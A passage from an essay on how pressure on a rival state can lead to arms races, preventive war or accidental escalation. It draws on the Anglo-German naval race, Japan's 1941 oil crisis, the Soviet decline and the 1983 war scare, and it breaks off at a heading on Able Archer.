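The equations don't determine which kind of rival it is, because they leave out choice. James Fearon, a political scientist, raises this objection to models of this type, in which governments can't look ahead or attack. The fixed reaction numbers are also doubtful, since Marshall read the classified studies as showing that American and Soviet forces responded to each other slowly and for many reasons. Richardson himself thought that *x* should stand for threats minus cooperation, so trade or agreements could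 slow a race. The equations are useful mainly for showing how a modest provocation can produce a large build-up, and why the rival's first response may not be its last.

### Britain and Germany at sea

In the naval race before 1914, Germany was the side applying pressure. Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, and a navy law of 1900 committed Germany to a fleet of 38 battleships. Tirpitz did not expect to match the Royal Navy. Under his plan, later known as the risk theory, Germany needed only a fleet so strong that Britain, even if it won a naval war, would lose too many ships to face France and Russia afterwards. He thought a ratio of about two German battleships to three British ones would be enough. British leaders would avoid a fight and, he hoped, accommodate German ambitions overseas.

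The theory required Britain to remain at odds with France and Russia, to keep much of its fleet far from home, and to tire of the expense before Germany did. Britain met none of these conditions. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which allowed the Admiralty to bring battleships back to home waters.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, including the many that Britain owned. Tirpitz answered with a 1908 law that raised construction to four big ships a year. British officials then feared that Germany was secretly building even faster, though this acceleration never appeared. In 1909, after a press campaign under the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", the government ordered eight dreadnoughts in a single year.

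In 1912 Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, announced that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in dreadnoughts and build two ships for each one that Germany added to its existing programme. British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907–08 to more than £50 million in 1914–15. By then the German government was putting its army first, because France and Russia were growing stronger on land. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, which was below the two-thirds that the risk theory required.

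In Richardson's terms, Tirpitz counted on British fatigue and underestimated British reaction. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, explained to King Edward VII why Britain reacted so strongly. If the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, but however strong the British fleet was, "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but British leaders overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade in any quarrel. Germans also worried that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbour before it was ready, and Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested this to the king.

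Which of the two models applies therefore depends on the side. Germany was using its fleet to extract concessions from Britain, so outbuilding it was a sound response that eventually worked. Pressure was about the worst policy available to Germany, because Britain feared for its survival and had more money for ships. Tirpitz could have learned this by 1909 at the latest.

It is harder to say how much the race contributed to the war. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, and armies drove its timetable. Jervis points out that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected both fleets in their bases, so neither navy had much reason to strike first. The race did its damage earlier, by helping to push Britain to the side of Germany's enemies. The strain of defending an empire and British worries about Russia in Asia also contributed to that shift.

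### Wars that followed arms races

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to find out whether arms races usually lead to war by examining 99 serious disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. He intended the resulting index to be high only when both sides were arming quickly at once. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

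Those numbers are extraordinary, and critics soon disputed them. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected to both the coding and the index, and couldn't reproduce the result. The index multiplies the two sides' rates of arming, so it can give a high score when one side arms very fast and the other hardly at all. Wallace also split each world war into pairs of countries, so the two wars supplied much of his evidence. For example, he counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, although the war was already under way. When Diehl recounted disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, the difference between those with and without arms races was small enough to be due to chance.

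Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war, and dropping the disputed world-war pairs changed little. Miller (2025), a political scientist who uses the debate to teach statistics, made a new list of confrontations between strategic rivals and classed those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars. He warns that his measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

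| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace's counts, about three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, but war was two to three times as common in these disputes as in others. None of the counts supports the maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war.

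Studies that count only disputes may be biased towards the critics of arms races, because they omit cases in which a build-up deterred a rival from starting a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by studying whole periods of rivalry, whether or not a dispute broke out. They found that disputes and wars were both more likely during arms races.

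The harder problem is establishing whether arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so an arms race would often precede a war that was coming anyway. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, which remains a fair description of the problem.

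Still, the added risk of war may exceed the break-even figure of 0.4 percentage points even if the link between arms races and war is mostly reverse causation. In Sample's count, war was 18 percentage points more likely after an arms race. If pressure sets off a race, one serious dispute follows, and arming caused only a fortieth of the 18 points, the added risk is about 0.45 points. This estimate is very rough, since many of the disputes predate nuclear weapons, which make war far more destructive and probably make leaders more careful.

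### Signals a greedy rival would not send

Jervis hoped that leaders who could see themselves through a rival's eyes would avoid needless spirals. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested part of that hope in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, a survey experiment on the public in the United States and China. Both publics showed signs of the thinking that drives the security dilemma, and the Chinese respondents showed more. Prompting people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. This may be because people who imagine the rival's view and find it hostile want more weapons.

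Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four factors that should, in theory, calm them: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on Chinese and American patterns of thought, also questions perspective taking as a remedy for misperception. All this is evidence about ordinary citizens, and reading a survey prompt is much less persuasive than watching a rival scrap its missiles.

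If sympathy and explanation do little, a frightened state needs to act in a way that shows its intentions. The main objection to showing them through restraint is that a greedy rival will exploit it. Partly because they thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, sets out the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state, which is to strengthen military advantages, show resolve and use economic and political policies to weaken it. This is close to cost imposition, but Glaser adds that the answer is not so simple when the other state is insecure.

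Andrew Kydd, who uses game theory to study trust between states, looks for concessions that a frightened state would make and a greedy one would not. Suppose that being trusted is worth 20 units to either kind of state, because it can then spend less on arms. If giving up a few old tanks means a frightened state loses 5 units and a greedy one loses 15, both would do it, and their rival couldn't tell them apart. If giving up most of the forces needed for an invasion means the frightened state loses 10 and the greedy one loses 50, only the frightened state would do it, which gives its rival evidence that it isn't greedy. If they disarmed completely, they might lose 30 and 100, so neither would do it.

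Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Glaser had similarly argued that a state can show benign aims by choosing defensive forces, which are of little use to a government that wants to expand. This works only if others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, which is hard with battleships.

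In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2021) had volunteers play a version of the game in an economics laboratory. The players cooperated less than the model predicted, and their initial trust in each other made a great difference. So reassurance is probably least effective between the rivals that need it most, and a single generous gesture may get no reply.

A state that is pressing a rival but is unsure about it can limit the damage from a mistake. Jervis recommends inspection and breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side sees whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. A state that can survive being cheated can try this, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has much less room to do so. Britain after 1933 could have tested German intentions with small offers while rearming faster, and would have lost little by it.

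A state can also choose measures that make sense whether its rival is greedy or frightened. Forces that can hold ground but not take it stop a greedy state and give a frightened one less to fear. But they can also make it easier to threaten others. According to Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the states of central Europe would realise that France could no longer come to their aid. Hardening Taiwan against invasion, Mahnken's example of denial, is closer to a purely defensive measure than placing long-range missiles on the island. But Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as part of China, and they may treat even mines and bunkers there as a threat.

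## When a pressed rival strikes before it weakens

Reassurance can ease a rival's doubts about what another state wants now, but it does much less to ease fear of what that state will be able to demand in ten years. Pressure adds to this fear because it is often meant to weaken the rival. A government that expects to grow weaker may decide to fight before that happens.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

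A state starts a preventive war because it expects its position to worsen. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years from having a nuclear weapon.

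Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers. Each would rather leave the other alone than risk a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no one can enforce a truce. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whichever strikes first wins 62% of the time. Striking first is then worth 52 to each. No division of 100 gives both sides 52, so one of them will always be tempted to attack. If the first striker won only 55% of the time, striking first would be worth 45, and any split that gave each side at least 45 would hold.

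Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then, and the idea began to worry them only late in the crisis. He thinks such an advantage mainly makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

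### A promise the stronger side would break

Fearon argues that if both sides know war is destructive, some peaceful settlement should leave each better off than fighting. A growing state should be able to buy off a declining one, so the declining state's fear does not by itself explain why it attacks.

Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that war costs each side 10. The pressed rival has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 to it and 20 to the pressing side. Both would prefer a peaceful split of, say, 70 to 30. But once the pressure has cut the rival's chance of winning to 30 per cent, the pressing side can expect 60 from a war and will accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves the rival at most 40. Leaving aside what the two share out before the shift, the rival can expect 60 from fighting now and at most 40 from waiting, so it fights.

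The pressing side ends up with 20. It would have been better off promising to settle for 30 forever, but once it was stronger it would have gained by breaking the promise, and the rival knows that. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The 40 is also generous to the rival. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the weaker one just enough to keep it from fighting, which here would be 20.

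In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This fear doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, since each side in the model knows exactly what the other wants. The rising state therefore can't solve the problem by proving that it isn't greedy, because even a moderate government would use its greater strength to get better terms.

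Compensation can solve this problem. If the pressing side irrevocably hands over 25 units at the start, the rival gets 65 in all and the pressing side 35, and both do better than they would in a war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too, giving them less reason to attack it. Giving the rival a large enough share of the prize before the shift would also work. If the two could divide 30 of the 100 units early and the rival took all 30, it could still get up to 31 of the remaining 70 later, for a total of 61.

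A promise would work if something enforced it. Suppose inspections or a limit on forces stopped the rival's chance of winning from falling below 55 per cent. The rival could then hope for as much as 65 in a later deal and would have no need to fight. In this example, a later deal can match an immediate war as long as the rival's chance falls by no more than 20 points, the two sides' combined costs of war. The gunslingers' truce also fails when the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined costs. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism is at work in preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

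Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

Other theorists have asked when decline becomes dangerous. Jack Levy's 1987 article on declining power treats the preventive motive as one pressure among several, and Fearon cites him for the view that it rarely causes war by itself. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that major wars usually begin with a militarily dominant state that believes its decline will be deep and unavoidable. Stephen Van Evera describes "windows", periods when a state has an opportunity that will fade or a weakness that will grow, and adds that a closing window also cuts diplomacy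 short. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first.

### Japan's oil

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had allied itself with Germany and Italy. The United States had answered with export bans on aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper. In July Japan prepared to send troops into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States late that month, a few days before the troops went in.

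Roosevelt did not mean to stop all trade with Japan. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), he wanted a noose that he could give "a jerk now and then", and he expected a complete oil ban to drive Japan into the Dutch East Indies. But Japanese buyers needed an export licence from the State Department and a permit from the Treasury to release their money. Officials in both departments who favoured harsher measures, among them Dean Acheson, refused every request. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. When Roosevelt discovered in August that oil shipments had stopped, he let the stoppage continue, for reasons that remain unclear.

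Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and the United States supplied at least three-quarters of those imports. Estimates of how long the stocks would last varied. In early September, Suzuki warned ministers and service chiefs that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict civilian rationing (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki*, 1941). Record estimates that the reserve would have lasted 18 to 24 months in normal use, and less if Japan went to war.

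Late in October, Suzuki's planners made a forecast for a war in which Japan captured the southern oilfields within four or five months. The figures survive in *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers prepared for the American army after the war. The oil used in each year can be calculated from the other columns.

| Year of war | Stock at start (million tons) | Expected production | Implied use | Stock at end |
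|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Without the captured oil, 8.4 million tons would have lasted 15 months at the first year's rate of consumption. Even with it, Japan would have had about 11 days' supply left at the end of the second year.

The naval balance was also moving against Japan. Its fleet had about 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941, and its planners expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944. Nagano (1941), in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, said that by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be hard to oppose. He also admitted that Japan could not invade the United States or break its will to fight. He wanted to avoid war if possible, but he did not want to fight later, on much worse terms.

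Japan's leaders set deadlines based on these forecasts. On 6 September they decided to complete preparations for war by about the end of October, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a page from Japan's official archive of Asian historical records. Later that month the army and navy chiefs demanded a choice between war and diplomacy by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north.

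On 12 October Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his foreign minister argued that a deal with Washington was still possible if Japan compromised on withdrawing from China. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, refused. Konoe resigned within days and Tojo replaced him.

Tojo's government then reviewed the whole question, including whether to wait until March 1942. The Liaison Conference's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) contains contradictory answers. The study of foreign relations favoured March, partly because Britain and the Soviet Union would be weaker in Asia by then. The military study found that waiting would make an offensive impossible, since the United States and its partners were adding about 4,000 troops a month in Malaya and the Philippines and building new air bases. The military view prevailed, and on 5 November the leaders agreed to go to war in early December unless talks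 succeeded by midnight on 30 November.

Japan made two final offers. Under Plan A, it would keep troops in parts of China for an unstated period and withdraw the rest within two years of a peace there. Under Plan B, a stopgap, Japan would advance no further than Indochina, and the United States would restore trade, supply oil and stop obstructing a Japanese settlement with China. American officials drafted their own truce, which the heads of the U.S. Army and Navy welcomed because it would give them more time, but the administration dropped it. On 26 November, Secretary of State Cordell Hull instead repeated the demand that Japan leave both China and Indochina. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

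Fearon's argument fits these talks closely. The Japanese ministries warned the emperor that if Japan gave way, a better-armed United States would ask for "more and more concessions". Washington could not be sure that Japan wouldn't use American oil to take the Dutch East Indies. Japan would also have lost resources and territory by leaving China, so each step towards a settlement would have weakened it for the next negotiation.

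Japan fits the example less well on the odds, because its leaders did not think that they had a 70 per cent chance. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had promised only six months to a year of success. But attacking can be the better choice even for a rival that will probably lose. If its chance of winning falls from 30 per cent to 5, fighting now is worth 20 and the best later deal is worth 15. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack would bring anything but disaster. Russian leaders had made a similar mistake in 1904, when they assumed that Japan would not dare attack them. The Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty and advised striking at once.

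### Did the embargo cause the attack?

Several scholars Record quotes think American pressure led Japan to attack. Bruce Russett holds that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo on strategic materials, and Roland Worth argues that the embargo led directly to Pearl Harbor. John Toland wrote that the Pacific War "need not have been fought" and blamed Washington for insisting on the liberation of China when it had never meant to fight for it. Copeland's work on trade supports a version of this view. He argues that dependence on imports keeps the peace only while a state expects the trade to continue, and Japan is one of his main cases.

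But on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an Imperial Conference had already approved the move into southern Indochina and resolved that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. Ian Kershaw argues that no faction in the Japanese elite could give up on victory in China or on dominating East Asia. Record calls the embargo a provocation, but he considers Japanese aggression the root cause of the war.

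Scholars also disagree about what Washington intended. Record describes officials turning a limited measure into a total embargo, whereas Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. If Lehmann is right, the attack was less the result of a bureaucratic accident than it seems.

The embargo probably determined when Japan attacked, and perhaps whether it attacked the United States at all. The July resolution accepted a risk of war but set no date. The Japanese army and navy did not settle their plan for simultaneous attacks on Malaya and the Philippines until mid-August, after the oil had stopped. The former officers who recorded this had an interest in showing that Japan had no choice, and their claim that the embargo came as a complete surprise is hard to believe after a year of tightening bans. Still, with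 oil and a stronger navy than it would ever have again, Japan might have waited to see whether Germany beat the Soviet Union.

Continued oil sales to Japan would have fuelled a war that was killing Chinese civilians in huge numbers, and perhaps the conquest of the Dutch East Indies as well. Roosevelt's critics have a stronger case against his eventual combination of policies. The United States cut off nearly all trade at once, asked Japan to give up most of what it had won since 1937, and had too few forces in Asia to make an attack look hopeless.

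The forces that the United States did send gave Japan another reason to strike. Roosevelt had kept the fleet in Hawaii as a deterrent, but Yamamoto observed that this also put the fleet within Japan's reach. Tokyo assumed that the United States would fight if Japan attacked British and Dutch colonies, though Roosevelt was far from sure that Congress would agree to go to war. Japan's motive for war was preventive, but its reasons for attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines were partly pre-emptive.

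### The Soviet Union did not strike

The Soviet Union's last decade is evidence that decline under pressure does not regularly lead to war. In the 1980s its economy had nearly stopped growing and the United States was rearming. The price of oil, its main export, fell by about half in 1986. Soviet leaders saw much of this. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, warned publicly that new Western electronics were making conventional weapons almost as destructive as nuclear ones. Yet the Soviet government left Afghanistan, let its eastern European allies break away in 1989, and collapsed in 1991 without attacking the West.

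Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason the Soviet Union did not strike as it declined. If the cost of war in the example rises from 10 to 1,000, fighting now is worth minus 930 even to a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning. Nuclear weapons also make decline less frightening. Japan in 1941 expected to be helpless within two years, but a Soviet Union with a stagnant economy and about 40,000 warheads could still deter an invasion. The weapons are probably enough to explain why it did not attack NATO.

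Mikhail Gorbachev's choices do much to explain why Moscow gave up eastern Europe. Nuclear weapons don't explain it, because Moscow had used tanks there in 1956 and 1968 without any Western military response. Gorbachev thought that security had to be mutual and that reform would revive the economy, so he did not see his country's decline as unavoidable. But he wasn't the only cautious Soviet leader. In December 1981 the Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev decided against invading Poland and left the Polish army to crush the Solidarity movement.

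Western assurances helped at particular moments. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and that neither side would seek military superiority. In 1990, with more than 300,000 Soviet troops still in East Germany, West Germany agreed to cap the size of its armed forces and provide about 15 billion marks in grants and credits, mostly to house and move those troops. This was compensation in Fearon's sense, delivered early and hard to take back. The American secretary of state, James Baker, also suggested in conversation that NATO would not move east. That was never put into a treaty, and it is still disputed whether it was a promise. NATO admitted its first former Soviet allies in 1999.

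The assurances came late, however, after the restraint over Poland, so they can't be the main explanation. Time may matter more, because the Soviet Union declined over decades and could try other remedies first, whereas Tokyo was measuring its remaining fuel in months.

### How often pressure leads to fighting

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, tested whether economic sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They found that force became significantly more likely after a state imposed sanctions, particularly if that state was a democracy. They argue that democratic leaders commit themselves in public but face domestic pressure to choose sanctions that cost their own voters little. Cheap sanctions don't convince the target that the other side would fight, so the target holds out, and the leaders must then escalate or back down.

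According to *Sanctioning violence*, countries under sanctions are also more likely to face military force from states that took no part in the sanctions. The proposed explanation is that sanctions mark a country as an acceptable target.

In this research the danger falls largely on the sanctioned country, whereas Japan attacked the state that had sanctioned it. The findings therefore support a general link between sanctions and fighting, but they offer little evidence of how often a pressured target strikes first. They also share a weakness with the studies of arms races, because governments impose sanctions in quarrels that are already serious, and some of these would have turned violent without sanctions.

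Preventive wars are harder to count because the count depends on motives. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy's view that the preventive motive is rarely sufficient can also be true, since leaders may worry about decline before most wars and still need another reason to start one. Germany feared Russia's growing army in 1914, but Fearon points out that its leaders at first hoped Russia would back down.

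Pre-emptive wars are easier to identify and very rare. Dan Reiter (1995) found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 war in the Middle East. Great powers in decline usually cut their commitments. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) found that they did so in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell sharply relative to others. Most of those cases came before nuclear weapons, so the Soviet retreat was less unusual than it seemed.

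Even a small added risk of war can outweigh the gains from pressure. In the earlier break-even calculation, an added risk of 0.4 per cent cancelled them. If one heavily pressed rival in a hundred started a war that it would otherwise have avoided, the added risk would be 1 per cent, two and a half times the break-even level.

### Signs of a closing window

The clearest sign in 1941 was that Japanese leaders moved from arguing about whether to fight to arguing about when. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and in November they saw Tokyo tell its negotiators to reach agreement by the 25th, later extended to the 29th, after which things were "automatically going to happen". A deadline set by fuel stocks, weather or a rival's building programme is harder for a government to move than one announced in a speech, so it deserves more attention.

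Other signs were public or nearly public. Konoe, who wanted to keep negotiating, lost office to the minister who had blocked him. Japan called up merchant ships and moved troops south, and it could not hold them ready for long without using them. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned Hull in early November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than yield to foreign pressure.

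On its own, Plan B was an ambiguous sign, because a rival that asks for a short truce and the return of a vital supply may be preparing to fight, playing for time, or looking for a way out. Officials can also exaggerate how little time they have left to act in order to win an argument at home. Japan's navy, for example, had been competing with the army for steel and oil for years.

The Soviet Union behaved differently in the late 1980s. It accepted inspectors at its missile sites and agreed to limits that would bind it for years, which a government expecting to fight soon would have little reason to do.

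The side applying pressure can also compare how long it needs to prepare for an attack with how long its rival can hold out. In the summer of 1941, Washington cut off oil that Japan could do without for perhaps a year or two, while the US Army was asking for several more months to prepare the Philippines. A few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft destroyed most of the American bombers in the Philippines on the ground.

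## Accidental war and the 1983 scare

Japan's leaders chose war in 1941 after months of argument, but pressure can also lead to a war that neither government chooses. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows through accidents, misreadings or routine military actions that no leader meant as escalation. A pilot strays across a border, or a radar crew mistakes a flock of geese for missiles. Such incidents also happen in calm years, usually without consequence. Under pressure they happen more often, and each side is more willing to believe the worst.

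### Threats that leave something to chance

Some governments risk accidental war on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a threat to start a nuclear war over a city such as West Berlin is hard to believe, because no sane leader would do it deliberately. But a leader can believably do something that might get out of hand, such as sending a convoy through a blockade. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", because the government making it doesn't fully control whether war follows.

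Suppose, as in the earlier break-even calculation, that the rival would lose 50 units by giving way and each side would lose 10,000 in a war. The rival does better to give way once the chance of war passes 0.5 per cent, so the pressing side might stage a confrontation with a 1 per cent chance of war. If the rival backs down in time, the pressing side loses almost nothing, but if it doesn't, each side has an expected loss of 100. The rival can also raise the risk, and the contest then favours whichever side will tolerate more danger.

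Few officials who apply peacetime pressure mean to use the risk of an accident as a threat. Those who send warships close to a rival's coast usually want to gather information or show confidence, and would prefer no risk of collision. Their intentions don't change that risk, and because they aren't using it as a threat, they are less likely to have estimated it.

### Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces

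The political scientist Barry Posen explained in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how a non-nuclear war in Europe could have turned nuclear without either side planning it. NATO air forces would have attacked Soviet radars and command posts to clear a path for their bombers, but the Soviet Union might have needed some of those sites to detect and respond to a nuclear attack. The US Navy planned to hunt submarines in northern waters, including some that carried the missiles Moscow was saving for retaliation. Each operation made sense as ordinary warfare, but Soviet leaders could have seen them as an attempt to disarm their country before a nuclear strike, which would have given them a reason to fire their weapons before they lost them.

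Soviet leaders had grounds for this worry, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Only about 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally at sea, and Moscow knew from a spy ring in the US Navy how well the Americans could track them. The bombers needed hours or days to prepare. Most of the weapons that could answer a surprise attack were therefore missiles in silos, which Moscow had to launch before American warheads arrived.

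### Minutes of warning

Soviet radars in the 1970s gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes, according to the advisory board. But NATO was about to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations these would cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes. The board thought Soviet leaders would have at most ten minutes to confer and decide, even in an attack from the United States. Only two or three of them could authorise a launch.

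The Soviet calculation was probably wrong. The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres, and Soviet leaders planned on that basis.

A government with so little time to respond to an attack can prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report one, which leaves almost no chance to catch a mistake. It can let more officers give the order, which increases the number of people who might give it wrongly. Or it can absorb the first strike, if it thinks enough of its weapons would survive.

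Pressure also makes false alarms more believable, so the danger can grow even if the warning equipment gets no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If its operators think the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, they should expect only about one alarm in 1,000 to be real, and they can safely wait. If a bad year has convinced them that the nightly chance is one in 1,000, they should expect the same alarm to be about as likely real as false.

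### A small risk over a long rivalry

If the chance of war each year is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The Cold War lasted about 45 years.

| Risk of war each year | Over 10 years | Over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 36% |

An added risk of war of one in 10,000 a year would be undetectable, but it adds up to about 0.45 per cent over 45 years. That is above the break-even level of 0.4 per cent for a single gain from pressure. The Cold War's peaceful end does not show that it was safe, since even at a risk of 1 per cent a year the superpowers had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding war over those 45 years.

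The yearly risk was surely not constant. If it was 0.1 per cent in 44 ordinary years and 3 per cent in one bad year, the bad year carried about as much risk as 30 ordinary ones. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether 1983 was such a year.

### From RYaN to Petrov's alarm

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made early warning of such a strike its top priority and called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 Moscow ordered the KGB's London office to report on the subject every two weeks, even if it had nothing new.

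The London officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports because headquarters wanted them. Analysts in Moscow also tended to see preparations for war in ordinary events. That October they noticed a surge of coded messages between London and Washington. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* attributes the surge to British anger at the American invasion of Grenada, a Commonwealth country.

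The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in danger below 40, and by 1984 the score was 45, according to the advisory board. Successful American pressure would have pushed the score towards the danger level. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had linked the score to any military plan.

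In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) describes RYaN as an unfinished research project. Warsaw Pact services did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. This is good evidence that no computer was about to set off a war. It matters less to whether Moscow feared an attack, because Moscow had already sent officers abroad to look for one and was receiving their reports.

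American forces had meanwhile been testing Soviet defences. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes secret probes of Soviet air and sea borders that even the intelligence officials assessing Soviet behaviour did not know about. In April 1983, during a large exercise in the North Pacific, US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, and Moscow formally protested.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, answered in *Pravda* that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Even a weak shield could have blunted Soviet retaliation after a surprise attack. American simulations of the period suggest that the Soviet Union could then have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, roughly a quarter of the 6,100 its plans required. But the shield did not exist, and Reagan thought it might take 20 years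 or more, so it was a poor reason to expect an attack that autumn.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul, and killed all 269 people aboard. Kryuchkov told the head of the East German secret police that the Soviets had been convinced it was a spy plane and would not have fired on an airliner. The American probes help to explain the mistake. Reagan's officials claimed more than they knew when they denounced the killing, and Soviet officials concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to make sure the missile deployments went ahead. Andropov wrote that the incident had dispelled any illusions about the administration.

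On 26 September Soviet satellites reported missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later said they had reported five. He judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles argues that commanders who expected a surprise attack would have challenged him. The argument is strong, because operators who thought an attack likely would have had much more reason to believe the alarm. It shows that the people on duty did not expect war that night, but not how another officer would have acted or what Petrov would have done with eight minutes.

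### Able Archer

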